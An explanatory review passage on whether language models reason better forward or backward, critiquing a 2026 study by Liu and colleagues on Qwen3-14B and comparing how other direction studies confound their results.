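In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to reason forward or backward. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate three kinds of problem from existing ones. Some swapped known and unknown quantities, some required finding the conditions behind an intermediate result, and some required finding the error in a faulty solution. DeepSeek-R1 then solved these problems by working back from the goal to the given facts.

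The models learned from examples of both directions, moving from easier problems to harder ones. They began each solution with a tag marking it as forward or backward. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for correct answers, for short correct solutions and for choosing the tag that a separate classifier labeled suitable.

The strongest model, based on Qwen3-14B, reasoned backward on 12 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, 30 per cent in MATH-500 and 22 per cent in the AIME competition. It did so on 79 per cent of the problems in the test set that Liu and colleagues built from their three kinds of problem. The model learned to vary its approach, although the reward for the tag encouraged this.

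The effect on accuracy was small:

| Test | Qwen3-14B (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| MATH-500 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| AIME | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Their own test set | 90.3 | 93.0 |

Liu and colleagues report an average of 87.4 per cent for the original model, but their four scores average 86.8. The trained model's average was 87.9, so the gain was about 1.2 percentage points rather than the half point they report. Solutions became 31 per cent shorter on average, as expected when the reward favours short correct answers.

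The researchers also picked out 171 problems from the three public tests that they judged easier to solve backward. If backward reasoning caused the improvement, the improvement should be clearest on these problems. The model answered 153 of them correctly before training and 158 after.

The intermediate results weaken the case further. After training on the examples of forward and backward solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 86.0 per cent, slightly less than at the start. It improved only after reinforcement learning, which also used new problems. To test whether direction mattered, Liu and colleagues would have had to train a second model in the same way on forward solutions alone.

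### Which comparisons isolate direction

Most of these experiments changed something besides direction:

| Study | What it reversed | What else changed | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Digits of the answer | Nothing | Ordinary order |
| *Thinking Forward and Backward*, undirected graphs | Written path | Wording of the request | Forward |
| *Thinking Forward and Backward*, directed graphs | Written path | Wording, and how easily the model can find each edge | Forward |
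| Matsutani and colleagues | Steps of a calculation | Content and length of the steps | Forward |
| Xu, Zheng and colleagues | Order of planning | Prompts and number of separate steps | Alternating |
| Liu and colleagues | Questions and solutions | Training data, reward and length | Both directions available |

Only the addition experiment changed just the direction, and the order whose steps were more local was slower to learn. The advantage of backward paths in trees therefore does not extend to every problem whose steps become local in reverse. A local step in a tree only matches two labels, which transformers learn quickly, while a local step in a sum of four numbers combines four digits at once.

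The comparisons of direction tested GPT-4o and smaller or older language models, so they do not show whether the same biases persist in the frontier models of 2026. Liu and colleagues included GPT-5 in their analysis of the 171 problems and found that it still overlooked possible cases, relied on unchecked assumptions and ignored constraints. But they did not instruct GPT-5 to solve the same problems in each direction, so its errors could reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than the direction of its reasoning.
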